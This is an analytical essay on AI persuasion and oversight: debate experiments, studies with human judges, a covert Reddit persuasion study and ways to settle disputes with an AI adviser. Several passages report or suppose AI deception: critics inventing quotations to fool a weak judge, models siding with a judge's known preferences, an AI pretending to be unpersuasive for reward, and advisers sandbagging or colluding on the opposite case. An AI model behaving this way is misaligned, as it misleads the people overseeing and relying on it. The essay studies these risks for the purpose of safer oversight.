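*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined when debate helps, using five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three pairs, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic had no effect.

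The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. Judges that only summarised the objections gained nothing, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the condition is plausible and would also apply to a hospital board. If the second adviser says that a trial left out patients who died early, someone on the board has to check whether it did.

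Rebuttals may matter more when the judge is weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level the original judge had reached without a reply.

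A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues measured a widening gap in skill most directly, by rating models in four oversight games, one of them debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that the chance of successful oversight fell in every game as the supervised system became stronger. Debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given gap.

Carro and colleagues found no simple relation between the gap in ability separating debaters from judges and the benefit of debate. Their debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their judges ranged from recent commercial models to small ones. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Debate also helped human judges,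 although they were probably further behind the debaters than the commercial models were. The researchers call their interpretation tentative because people and language models differ in more than ability.

### Judges who already hold a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who, like the members of the hospital board and unlike judges of a hidden story, had opinions to defend. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They first said whether they thought specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They then questioned either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, all of which could cite research, and answered again.

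Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. Consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The two methods differed by 15 points among people with mainstream views and by 5 points among the sceptics, though the 5-point difference could be due to chance.

In 223 of the consultancy sessions, the AI argued against the answer that the participant had just given, which made these sessions small human–AI disputes. The AI persuaded 75 per cent of the participants who disagreed with it when it was right and 51 per cent when it was wrong. Its success was therefore evidence that it was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, enough to raise a probability of 50 per cent to 60 per cent.

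However, the participants had initially been right in 63 per cent of these disputes and the AI in 37 per cent. The published percentages imply that 133 people gave way, of whom 62, or 47 per cent, ended up with the right answer. That is close to the 45 per cent in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues. Of the 90 who held out, 77 per cent were right.

People who give way would do better if the adviser had a better record. Suppose the AI had been right 90 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, and made errors independently of the participants, but persuaded people at the rates found here. Then 89 per cent of the people who gave way would have ended up right, but the AI would already have been right in 84 per cent of its disputes before anyone argued.

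Fewer participants switched answers after a debate than after a consultancy. About 63 per cent of those who switched after a debate ended up right, compared with 48 per cent after any consultancy. Debate especially protected unsure participants, apparently because an opponent supplied knowledge they lacked. Among participants who had given the right answer with little confidence, 41 per cent abandoned it after a consultancy, compared with 12 per cent after a debate.

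Carro and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer debaters and less familiar subjects, such as the safety of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge read one debate or took part in one consultancy. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with consultancy.

The rise is statistically significant, but the people who read debates happened to start below 50 per cent, so even answering at random the second time would have raised their score. About 53 of 92 answers were correct after debate and about 39 of 80 after consultancy, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. The result matters mainly because the larger experiments found a difference in the same direction.

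The researchers also combined the judges' answers into group votes, giving confident judges more weight. Accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it, the best result for any of their methods. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. If the hospital board commissioned a debate, its nine members might do better to vote before discussing it.

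### Sincere debaters and partial checks

Experimenters usually tell a debater which answer to defend, so a debater on the wrong side may know that it is wrong. A real adviser that is mistaken about sepsis believes what it says, to the extent that an AI has beliefs. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to separate arguing for a belief from arguing against it. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently across rewordings. The models then argued both for and against the positions they had taken.

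The debaters persuaded an AI judge more often when they argued for their own positions. Since these questions have no agreed answers, truth could not explain the difference. In other experiments, some of the advantage of arguing for the true answer may therefore come from arguing for what one believes, since language models mostly believe true things about the stories they have read. If so, debate would reveal what the debaters believe, and it would fail on any question where both are mistaken.

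Another AI judge, which compared arguments side by side, rated the ones against the model's own position higher in quality. A listener who goes by how well made an argument seems could therefore favour the less sincere side.

Two more of their findings are relevant to the hospital board. When the models could choose which side to argue and knew something about the judge's personality, they tended to pick the side the judge would like, even if they had taken the opposite position earlier. A board should therefore not let its adviser know which policy it prefers. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage, which supports Irving and colleagues' suggestion to run each debate in both orders.

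Letting a judge check a few of the debaters' claims can make its verdicts worse. In a small experiment with AI judges, two copies of the model Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented continents, which they had read about and the judge had not. The judge could put a limited number of factual claims to a third copy, which had the text and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". When the judge was the same size as the debaters, the dishonest side won 1.9 per cent of debates with no checks, about 9 per cent with one or two, and 5.3 per cent with five. In a smaller set of debates with 20 checks, the dishonest side never won.

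Some of the damage came from the checker, which rejected some honest claims because the text didn't mention one detail in them. In other cases the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side, and then trusted that side more. A smaller judge made this second mistake in most of the verdicts that checking spoiled.

The questions may have been too easy, since a judge who knew nothing about the continents was right 98 per cent of the time. In the published sample question, only the correct answer contains precise figures, so the judge may have recognised the right answers by their style. Even so, the failures are familiar from human arguments. A board member who confirms that the adviser quoted a survival rate correctly may then trust its whole case, although the rate has no bearing on whether waiting is safe.

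### One AI arguing and two AIs debating

The three experiments with human judges can be compared. For the hidden stories, the baseline is the accuracy of people who had no help, and for the other two experiments it is the judges' own accuracy before they heard any argument.

| Experiment | One AI arguing | Two AIs debating |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
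| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026), unfamiliar science | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

A single AI that was right half the time helped people only when they could rely on verified quotations from a text that settled the question. In other cases, its arguments changed people's views without making them more accurate. Similarly, GPT-4o could raise or lower people's belief in conspiracy theories by about the same amount. When two AIs debated, accuracy rose in all three experiments.

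Debate multiplied the odds that human judges were right by about five for the hidden stories, 1.9 for the unfamiliar science and 1.4 for the COVID-19 claims. The invented rule in the earlier hospital board example, that arguing for the truth doubles a side's odds, falls within this range, but only the experiment with hidden stories clearly supports a figure that high.

None of these debaters was a superhuman persuader under the experiment's conditions. Even Claude Opus 4.5 had only three turns of about 100 words, and in the comparison with elite debaters, short replies removed the AI's lead. The debaters were also evenly matched by design, and they had no aims beyond the game that they might have shared.

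The sepsis question is more like the COVID-19 claims than the stories. The evidence is spread over many studies, the board members already have opinions, and no single passage settles the matter. Unlike the researchers, the board will never see an answer key, so it could not tell from the debates alone whether they were improving its accuracy. If debate multiplied its odds of being right by 1.4, a board that started at 50 per cent would reach 58 per cent.

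## Evidence from outside paid studies

The listeners in the controlled experiments had signed up to take part, usually for money. If AI is as persuasive as those experiments suggest, the campaigns and governments that use it on the general public should be getting results. Tadepalli looked for such results in November 2026, shortly after the US midterm elections, and found hardly any.

### Elections and influence operations

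Tadepalli accepts the laboratory findings. Besides the comparison with elite debaters, he cites a study in which AIs talked with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The effects were several times as large as those of typical political adverts. Yet midterm campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts and admitted that these were not very effective. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of this spending and lost heavily. If the adverts had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than their polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

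The election result is weak evidence about AI's persuasiveness. Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The adverts also weren't interactive, and AI had been most persuasive in conversation.

A few campaigns had chatbots exchange text messages with voters. One campaign reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted. This is a failure as a way of reaching an electorate, but those few people stayed for at least an hour without being paid, while a typical conversation in the expert comparison lasted fourteen minutes. The figures don't show whether these voters changed their minds, or how many would have replied to a human volunteer.

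Covert influence operations have done no better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. He doubts they persuaded anyone but has no measurement. Investigators may also tend to catch the clumsier operations.

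His explanation is that studies make persuasion unusually easy. Participants volunteer their attention for a long, dense conversation, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. A doorstep canvasser first has to get people to listen. David Rand, who has run some of the laboratory studies, agrees that getting people to engage with a chatbot is hard, according to AIhub.

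### How many people accept a conversation

In August 2026, a news feature in *Science* reported an attempt to measure this. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the feature, says that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. The figure comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), but it measures something slightly different.

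The researchers ran two advertising campaigns on Meta's platforms in early 2025, inviting people to chat with an AI. The second campaign offered them a dollar.

| | Unpaid advert | Advert offering $1 |
|---|---|---|
| People or accounts reached | 14,523 | 8,253 |
| Wrote at least one message | 55 | 102 |
| Wrote at least two messages | not given | 73 |

The 73 are therefore the people who wrote at least two messages. Another 29 wrote one. A further 146 opened the paid conversation and wrote nothing, and at least 66 of those still asked for the dollar. Most of the other 8,000 probably just scrolled past an advert, so they did not clearly refuse to talk to an AI.

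Chen and colleagues found that once people were listening, a chatbot persuaded them about as well as campaign videos did. Their two survey experiments covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, and included more than 10,000 Americans. They told the chatbot to keep each reply under 60 words, to match the rhythm of natural conversation. The result may understate what a chatbot can do, because a similar limit removed the AI's lead over coached debaters in the 2026 experiments.

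The researchers also estimated that winning a vote would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video adverts. This comparison depends on a guess about how much of an advert's effect in a survey would remain in a real campaign. Twelve experts gave estimates with a median of 14 per cent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 per cent, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. With the median estimate, adverts would cost about $7 per vote, and chatbots would be seven to ten times as expensive. Attention is therefore an even bigger obstacle to mass persuasion by chatbot than the published costs suggest.

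### The secret experiment on Reddit

Members of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders awards the successful comment a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in these discussions, 1,783 of them by The Decoder's count.

An anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another model chose among them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. Some replies drew on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from their earlier posts. Others came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

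The personalised replies won a delta 18 per cent of the time, the generic ones 17 per cent, the imitations of successful comments 9 per cent and human comments 3 per cent. The draft claims that the AI surpassed all known benchmarks of human persuasiveness, although by its own figures about 2 per cent of the forum's most experienced persuaders did better than the personalised replies.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but defended the study as too important not to run. They said disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. Casey Fiesler,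 an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Reddit threatened legal action, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

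The study is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check the data, and the draft gives several reasons for doubt. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of AI reply, but they had no randomly assigned human replies. The 3 per cent figure covers every comment that directly answered a post, including hasty ones, whereas each AI reply was the best of 16. The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone had since deleted them. If the AI had won no deltas on those, its two highest rates would fall to about 8 per cent. A poster can also award a delta for one good point while keeping most of the original opinion.

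The false identities make the result especially hard to apply to human–AI disputes. Someone persuaded by a rape survivor's account of what happened to her is relying on testimony, and here the testimony was invented. A hospital board knows that its adviser is an AI, so the adviser could not use this method. The draft doesn't report how persuasive the comments were without a false persona.

Two of the draft's findings match the controlled experiments, in which personal information added little and training a model to imitate successful conversations did not help. The draft is at most weak evidence that AI can persuade unpaid people who have already asked for an argument.

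### What developers count as a persuasion risk

AI developers also think of persuasion mainly as something people might do to the public with their products. In 2023, OpenAI planned to track persuasion as a potentially severe risk, along with cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical and biological threats. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, and persuasion is no longer one of them. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that the company's recent models had by then reached "medium" risk for persuasion. Chen and colleagues object that one such rating, for the model o1, was based mainly on how persuasive people thought its messages were, which rarely predicts whether messages change attitudes.

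OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It argued that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He also consulted OpenAI's o3 model and got a recommendation to restore the category.

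Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added "harmful manipulation" to the capabilities it monitors (Google DeepMind, 2025). The term means a model's power, if misused, to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind measures this by randomly assigning participants to explicit steering by an AI, non-explicit steering or a comparison without AI. It still called the category exploratory in March 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026). Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, keeps the category and lists it under misuse.

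Neither company's description of the risk covers an adviser that argues sincerely and skilfully for the wrong sepsis policy, because nobody would be misusing it. A board therefore can't infer from these frameworks that a developer has tested its AI for this problem.

### What carries over to a dispute

Lack of attention limits mass persuasion but hardly affects a dispute. Of the people who saw the paid advert, 0.9 per cent wrote two messages to the chatbot. If 5 per cent of those changed their minds, as Chen and colleagues assume, the chatbot would persuade four or five of every 10,000 people who saw the advert. If all 10,000 were paying attention, as a hospital board does when it calls a meeting to hear its adviser, the same rate would mean 500 people persuaded.

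Many people also talk to AI by choice. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and the Huxiu writer says he now routinely discusses the news with one. An AI adviser or colleague would talk to the same people repeatedly, which gives it more chances to persuade them. Chen and colleagues studied only single conversations, but they think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them.

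The rest of Tadepalli's explanation does apply to disputes. Consultants who have followed the one-hour rule for years, and who would be held responsible for a death, may be much harder to persuade than survey participants with a mild opinion on tuition fees. They may also start out trusting the adviser less. Laboratory results could therefore overstate how often an AI would win a real dispute, even with everyone's full attention.

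People at work can also reconsider after an argument. The Huxiu writer, who admits to being a relentless arguer, recalls a colleague who came to his office to dispute something and left convinced. Back at his desk, the colleague thought it through and decided he had been talked into it. Board members don't get this chance to reconsider if they vote before leaving the room.

### A record that would show more

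A log of disagreements between experts and AI systems at work could show which side was right, unlike an election result or a delta on Reddit. It would need to record what each side thought before the discussion, who gave way, and what later turned out to be true. The main comparison would be how often experts ended up with the right answer when they gave way and when they held out. In the COVID-19 consultancies, participants who gave way ended up right 47 per cent of the time and those who held out 77 per cent, but they were laypeople and the AI was wrong in most of the disagreements. About 200 cases in which an expert gave way would usually be enough to distinguish a 60 per cent success rate from 50 per cent.

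The sepsis dispute would be a poor entry in such a log. If the board adopts waiting, it will learn how many patients die under that policy, but not how many would have died under the old one. Forecasts avoid this problem. If the hospital's planner and an AI disagree about how many emergency patients will arrive in January, the hospital will find out in February, whichever of them won the argument.

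Even a long log of forecasts would not show whether the planner gave way because of the AI's arguments or because of its reputation. The hospital could separate the two by showing her only the AI's number in a random half of their disagreements and letting the AI argue for its number in the other half. If the arguments carry information, adding them should raise the rate at which she gives way by more when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

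## Ways to settle a dispute that do not depend on who argues better

A hospital can settle a disagreement about how many patients it had in January by counting them, and some other disputes can also be settled by a check that doesn't depend on who argues better. But people must first agree on what to check, and a persuasive AI can influence what they agree on.

### Proofs that a machine checks

Mathematics comes closest to removing persuasion altogether. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, an author states a theorem and its proof as code, and a program called a proof checker tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Even an AI that could persuade any mathematician of anything would have almost no chance of getting a false theorem past the checker, so the checker's acceptance is very strong evidence that the theorem is true.

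On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced hundreds of new results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

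A day later the company withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had a Lean proof, as thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the successes. This selection makes merely persuasive arguments less trustworthy, but it does not weaken a proof that has passed the checker. Experts can also rely on the conclusion of such a proof without following it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) mentions a mathematician who could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. With a Lean proof, he could at least have known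 whether the result was true.

People still have to agree that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2). They write that beyond any number there are two primes that differ by at most 2, but forget to require that the primes be different. The statement is then trivially true, since any prime differs from itself by 0, and the checker will accept a proof of it. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a collection of 68 problems for which an AI wrote 18 of the formal statements. Epoch AI admits that its staff are not Lean experts and that there may be errors.

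A written argument can also be wrong even when the Lean proof attached to it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a false proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, so the Lean proof did not confirm the written argument.

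They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For example, one estimate in the paper is stronger than the version in the Lean code. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch hardly matters in a dispute about whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to readers who rely on the written explanation, because an AI could still persuade them of a false step in it.

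Proof checkers suit disputes about mathematics and software, and small parts of other disputes. The hospital's adviser could prove that seven nurses can check 40 stable patients every hour if each check takes ten minutes. That would settle the arithmetic. The board would still have to decide whether a check really takes ten minutes and whether hourly checks are enough to make waiting safe, and a persuasive adviser would concentrate on those two questions.

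### Predictions agreed in advance

Questions about the world rarely have proofs, but two parties who disagree about one often expect different things to happen. They can write down their predictions before anyone looks at the result, then compare both with what happened.

Suppose the adviser expects 2 in 100 stable patients to deteriorate before their test results arrive, while the sceptics on the board expect 6 in 100. They agree to follow the next 100 patients who wait. If two deteriorate, that result is about 6.6 times as probable on the adviser's figure as on the sceptics'. If six do, it is about 14 times as probable on the sceptics' figure. Three or four would leave the odds close to where they started, so they would have to follow more patients. The board would learn how often stable patients deteriorate, which was its first objection to waiting, but not whether waiting is the better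 policy overall.

A board that thinks waiting is dangerous may not want to try it on 100 patients. It could instead ask both sides to predict what last year's records show about patients who got their antibiotics late, if neither side has seen those records. This is quicker and safer but less conclusive, because doctors may have let the healthiest patients wait.

A series of predictions builds a track record and provides the feedback that people needed, in experiments by Jones and colleagues, to tell a reliable AI from an unreliable one. Records work best when the scoring discourages forecasters from overstating their confidence. One common method expresses each forecast as a number between 0 and 1 and counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The penalty is the square of the difference. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a penalty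 of 0.21 for saying so and 0.29 for claiming 99 per cent. An AI that overstates its confidence to win an argument would therefore damage its record, even if the tactic might help it in that argument.

A persuasive adviser can still influence which test the parties choose. It could steer the board towards a prediction that would come true whether or not waiting is safe, such as that most patients will recover. Before accepting a test, board members should each write down how likely the adviser would be to pass even if it were wrong. The adviser could also explain away a bad result. The parties can limit this by agreeing beforehand which result would count against each of them, and by using a figure from hospital records instead of someone's impression. The Manifold wager lacked that protection, because the person everyone was trying to persuade also decided the outcome.

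### Asking for the opposite case

A board that can't check its AI adviser's conclusion can still test how much weight the adviser's arguments deserve. It can ask the AI, or a copy of it, to argue equally hard for the opposite policy. If both cases convince people, the board should discount both.

Suppose the board recruits 12 doctors from other hospitals. Six hear one copy of the adviser argue for waiting, and the other six hear a second copy argue for the one-hour rule. In each group, five of the six come to favour the side they heard, so the doctors' verdicts give the board no reason to move from its starting belief. The board should still keep any facts from either case that it can verify.

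The table shows what to expect when one listener hears each case, assuming even starting odds and the invented win rates from the earlier examples.

| Arguer | Both cases convince | Only one convinces | Chance that the only convincing case is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consultant | 21% | 58% | 84% |
| Strong AI | 76% | 23% | 83% |
| Superhuman AI | 94% | 6% | 84% |

When the same arguer makes a convincing case for each side, the two wins cancel exactly, however skilled the arguer is. A superhuman AI can usually do this, so the board usually learns nothing from the test about whether the AI's claim is true. The test does keep the board from mistaking the AI's win for evidence. In the few cases where only one side convinces, the board learns much more than it would from hearing a single case.

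Costello and colleagues in effect ran this test on conspiracy theories. GPT-4o shifted people's beliefs about as far when it argued for a conspiracy theory as when it argued against one, so people who had heard only one side should have given little weight to the fact that they had changed their minds. The test doesn't require rebuttals or a judge who can follow them, as debate does, but it also doesn't expose either side's errors.

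The test's main weakness is that it requires equal effort on both sides. An adviser that wants the hospital to adopt waiting could make a deliberately weak case for the one-hour rule, and its copy might do the same. The board would then see one strong case and one weak case and draw the wrong conclusion. An AI could also argue less well for a position because it considers that position false, or refuse to argue for it, as GPT-5.2 often did with conspiracy theories. Either response reveals what the AI believes, and the board should treat that belief as testimony. Using another developer's AI for the opposite case makes collusion less likely, but the two AIs may then differ in skill. The test is more trustworthy when both cases turn out to be persuasive, because an AI has no obvious way to fake a persuasive case for the side it opposes.

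### Scoring a network of arguments

Tor Okland Barstad has proposed applying the same idea to a whole standard of argument. In *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, an AI divides its case into small pieces, each either an assumption or a single step of reasoning, and links them into a network. Human reviewers judge each piece separately, preferably without knowing what the whole argument is about. Another system would usually predict their judgements, so few people would have to read what a possibly manipulative AI had written, and the network could be far too long for anyone to review.

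A scoring rule combines these judgements. It can account for how confident the reviewers are, how many assumptions the case needs, and whether the conclusion rests on several independent lines of support or on one long chain of reasoning. It can also restrict the AI to a few forms of argument, which Barstad compares to magicians setting rules for other magicians, such as banning cards.

Other AIs then try to build high-scoring networks for contradictory conclusions, and earn a reward if they succeed. Barstad calls the scope for doing this "wiggle room". Suppose the same reviewers would accept every step of an argument that waiting saves more lives, and also every step of an argument that the one-hour rule saves more lives. At least one of those steps must be false, so a high score under that scoring rule would mean little on this question.

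Finding a contradiction also helps to improve the rule. *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, an unfinished draft of the proposal, suggests giving more weight to reviewers who are harder to lead into contradictions, and looking for steps that these reviewers doubt more often than other reviewers do. As a rough illustration, if ordinary reviewers wrongly accept one false step in 100, an AI that tries 1,000 will find about ten that they accept, and a single one might support a false conclusion. If the most careful reviewers accept only one in 10,000, the AI has about a 10 per cent chance of finding any in 1,000 tries.

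A lack of contradictions would not show that high-scoring conclusions were true. In *Tor Okland Barstad's Shortform*, Barstad concedes that a scoring rule could prevent contradictions by favouring wrong conclusions. For example, a rule that scored every argument for waiting high and every argument against it low would be consistent. Barstad would therefore restrict the rules that AIs may propose, for instance by hiding the topic from the part that calculates the score. One commenter asked how humans could tell whether a superintelligent AI had correctly described the conditions under which people are hard to fool. Testing for contradictions answers only part of that question, because reviewers could all share an error that never produces a contradiction.

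Barstad intends the method for hypothetical future systems, so nobody can yet judge it by results. It would need accurate predictions of human judgement and AIs that really tried to find contradictions. Its strict rules would limit deception, but they would also exclude some true conclusions by restricting what anyone can argue for. Barstad thinks it might work for mathematics and computer science but fail elsewhere. A hospital board could use a simple version now by asking outside doctors to judge individual steps of an argument without telling them which policy each step supports.

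### Training for correctness without persuasiveness

All of these methods take the AI's persuasive ability as given. Michael Dickens, who writes about the risks of AI, has asked whether developers could instead train an AI to be good at finding correct answers and bad at persuading people of incorrect ones. He worries that an AI with good intentions could reach a badly mistaken view of ethics and convince everyone of it.

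Dickens points out that training an AI in moral philosophy by having professional philosophers grade its arguments would reward arguments that sound right to philosophers, whether or not they are right. He sketches an alternative that uses questions with provable answers. The AI argues for an answer and a person rates the argument. If the person approves of an argument for a provably wrong answer, the AI receives a penalty instead of a reward.

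The penalty helps to the extent that it lowers the AI's win rate more when the AI is wrong than when it is right. If training reduced the superhuman AI's win rate from 95 to 30 per cent when it was wrong and left it at 99 per cent when it was right, a win would raise a listener's confidence that the AI was right from 50 to 77 per cent. If training instead reduced the win rate to 48 per cent when the AI was wrong and 50 per cent when it was right, the AI would persuade fewer people, but its wins would be no more informative than before.

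Dickens thinks his proposal probably wouldn't work, and says it is unclear whether it would reduce risk or increase it. An AI might only pretend to be unpersuasive to earn the reward. It could also learn not to mislead people on questions where trainers can prove it wrong, but remain just as persuasive on the ethical questions that worry him, where they can't. The truth constraint on GPT-4o has a similar limit, because it depends on the model correctly identifying false claims. Dickens favours pausing the development of the most advanced AI and regards ideas like his proposal as contingency plans, though he still suspects there is some way to separate correctness from persuasiveness.

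### Rules that end the argument

A board that has no proof, test or specially trained adviser still needs to decide when to end the discussion and what happens then. Rules for closing a dispute limit what persuasion alone can achieve, but they don't determine who is right, and each has a drawback when the AI is right.

A time limit reduces how many attempts the AI gets, so a win within it is stronger evidence that the AI is right than a win after fifty conversations. Limits on speed and length also removed the AI's lead over coached debaters. But a correct case about sepsis may take longer to make than a misleading one, and the board will sometimes stop before hearing the point that would have changed its mind.

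A delay before the vote lets people reconsider away from the person or AI that persuaded them. In the comparison with expert persuaders, most of the AI's effect had disappeared five to ten months later. But waiting alone may not improve decisions, because people may forget good arguments as quickly as bad ones. A delay improves accuracy mainly if somebody uses it to check the evidence. It does the most harm when the decision is urgent. If the new policy would prevent one death a month, postponing it for three months would result in three more deaths.

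Another example from mathematics combines delay with outside advice. In October 2026 OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that the committee's members "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before they release it. The delay does physicists little harm, since most already assume the theory is sound. But a superhuman persuader could convince the committee of a flawed proof, and nobody else can find the error while the proof is secret. Outside advisers protect a hospital board best when they examine the trials and patient records before they hear the AI's case.

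Votes help if the members form their opinions separately. Suppose each of nine board members has a 60 per cent chance of voting to switch to waiting if it is the better policy, and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't. A simple majority adopts waiting 73 per cent of the time when it should and 27 per cent when it shouldn't. If the rules require six votes, those figures fall to 48 and 10 per cent. A vote to switch is then better evidence that waiting is right, with a likelihood ratio of 4.9 instead of 2.8, but the board rejects waiting more than half the time when it is the better policy. If the adviser persuades members equally well whether it is right or wrong, a higher threshold only makes a switch less likely.

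The strictest rule is to keep a default unless independent evidence supports changing it. Even if the adviser won the argument, the board would keep the one-hour rule until evidence such as a trial, an outside review or the adviser's proven record on similar questions supported waiting. How much evidence the board should demand depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If wrongly adopting waiting would cause three times as many deaths as wrongly keeping the one-hour rule, the board should change only when it is more than 75 per cent confident that waiting is better. A proven record of being right 90 per cent of the time could justify that confidence.

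Defaults block many improvements when an AI is usually right but can't prove it. Suppose the adviser is right in 90 of 100 disputes, the board has no record to show this, and other evidence turns up in only half of the cases where the adviser is right. The default would prevent ten mistakes and block 45 improvements, so it would be worth having only if a mistake did at least four and a half times as much harm as a missed improvement. It also favours the existing policy, which may never have had good evidence behind it.

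A superhuman persuader can argue that the present dispute deserves an exception to any of these rules. It might be right, but it could make a convincing case even if it were wrong. The board can protect itself by adopting the rules before a dispute begins and applying any changes only to later disputes.

### Values and philosophy

Even a perfect trial would leave some disagreements unresolved. Suppose everyone on the board accepts that waiting would cause one additional death a year and spare 500 patients antibiotics they didn't need. Some members find this trade-off acceptable and others don't. They expect the same observations, so comparing their predictions can't settle the dispute. A proof checker could show that one member's principles contradict each other, but not which principle to give up. If the adviser can convince people of either view, the two-sided test will reveal that, but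 it won't settle the question.

A survey or a vote can settle a dispute about what the patients or the board want. The hospital should hold it before the adviser speaks, because otherwise it may measure preferences that the adviser has just created. Many people think some moral questions have right answers that don't depend on what anyone wants. They know no way to find those answers except reflection and argument, and a superhuman persuader makes argument unreliable.

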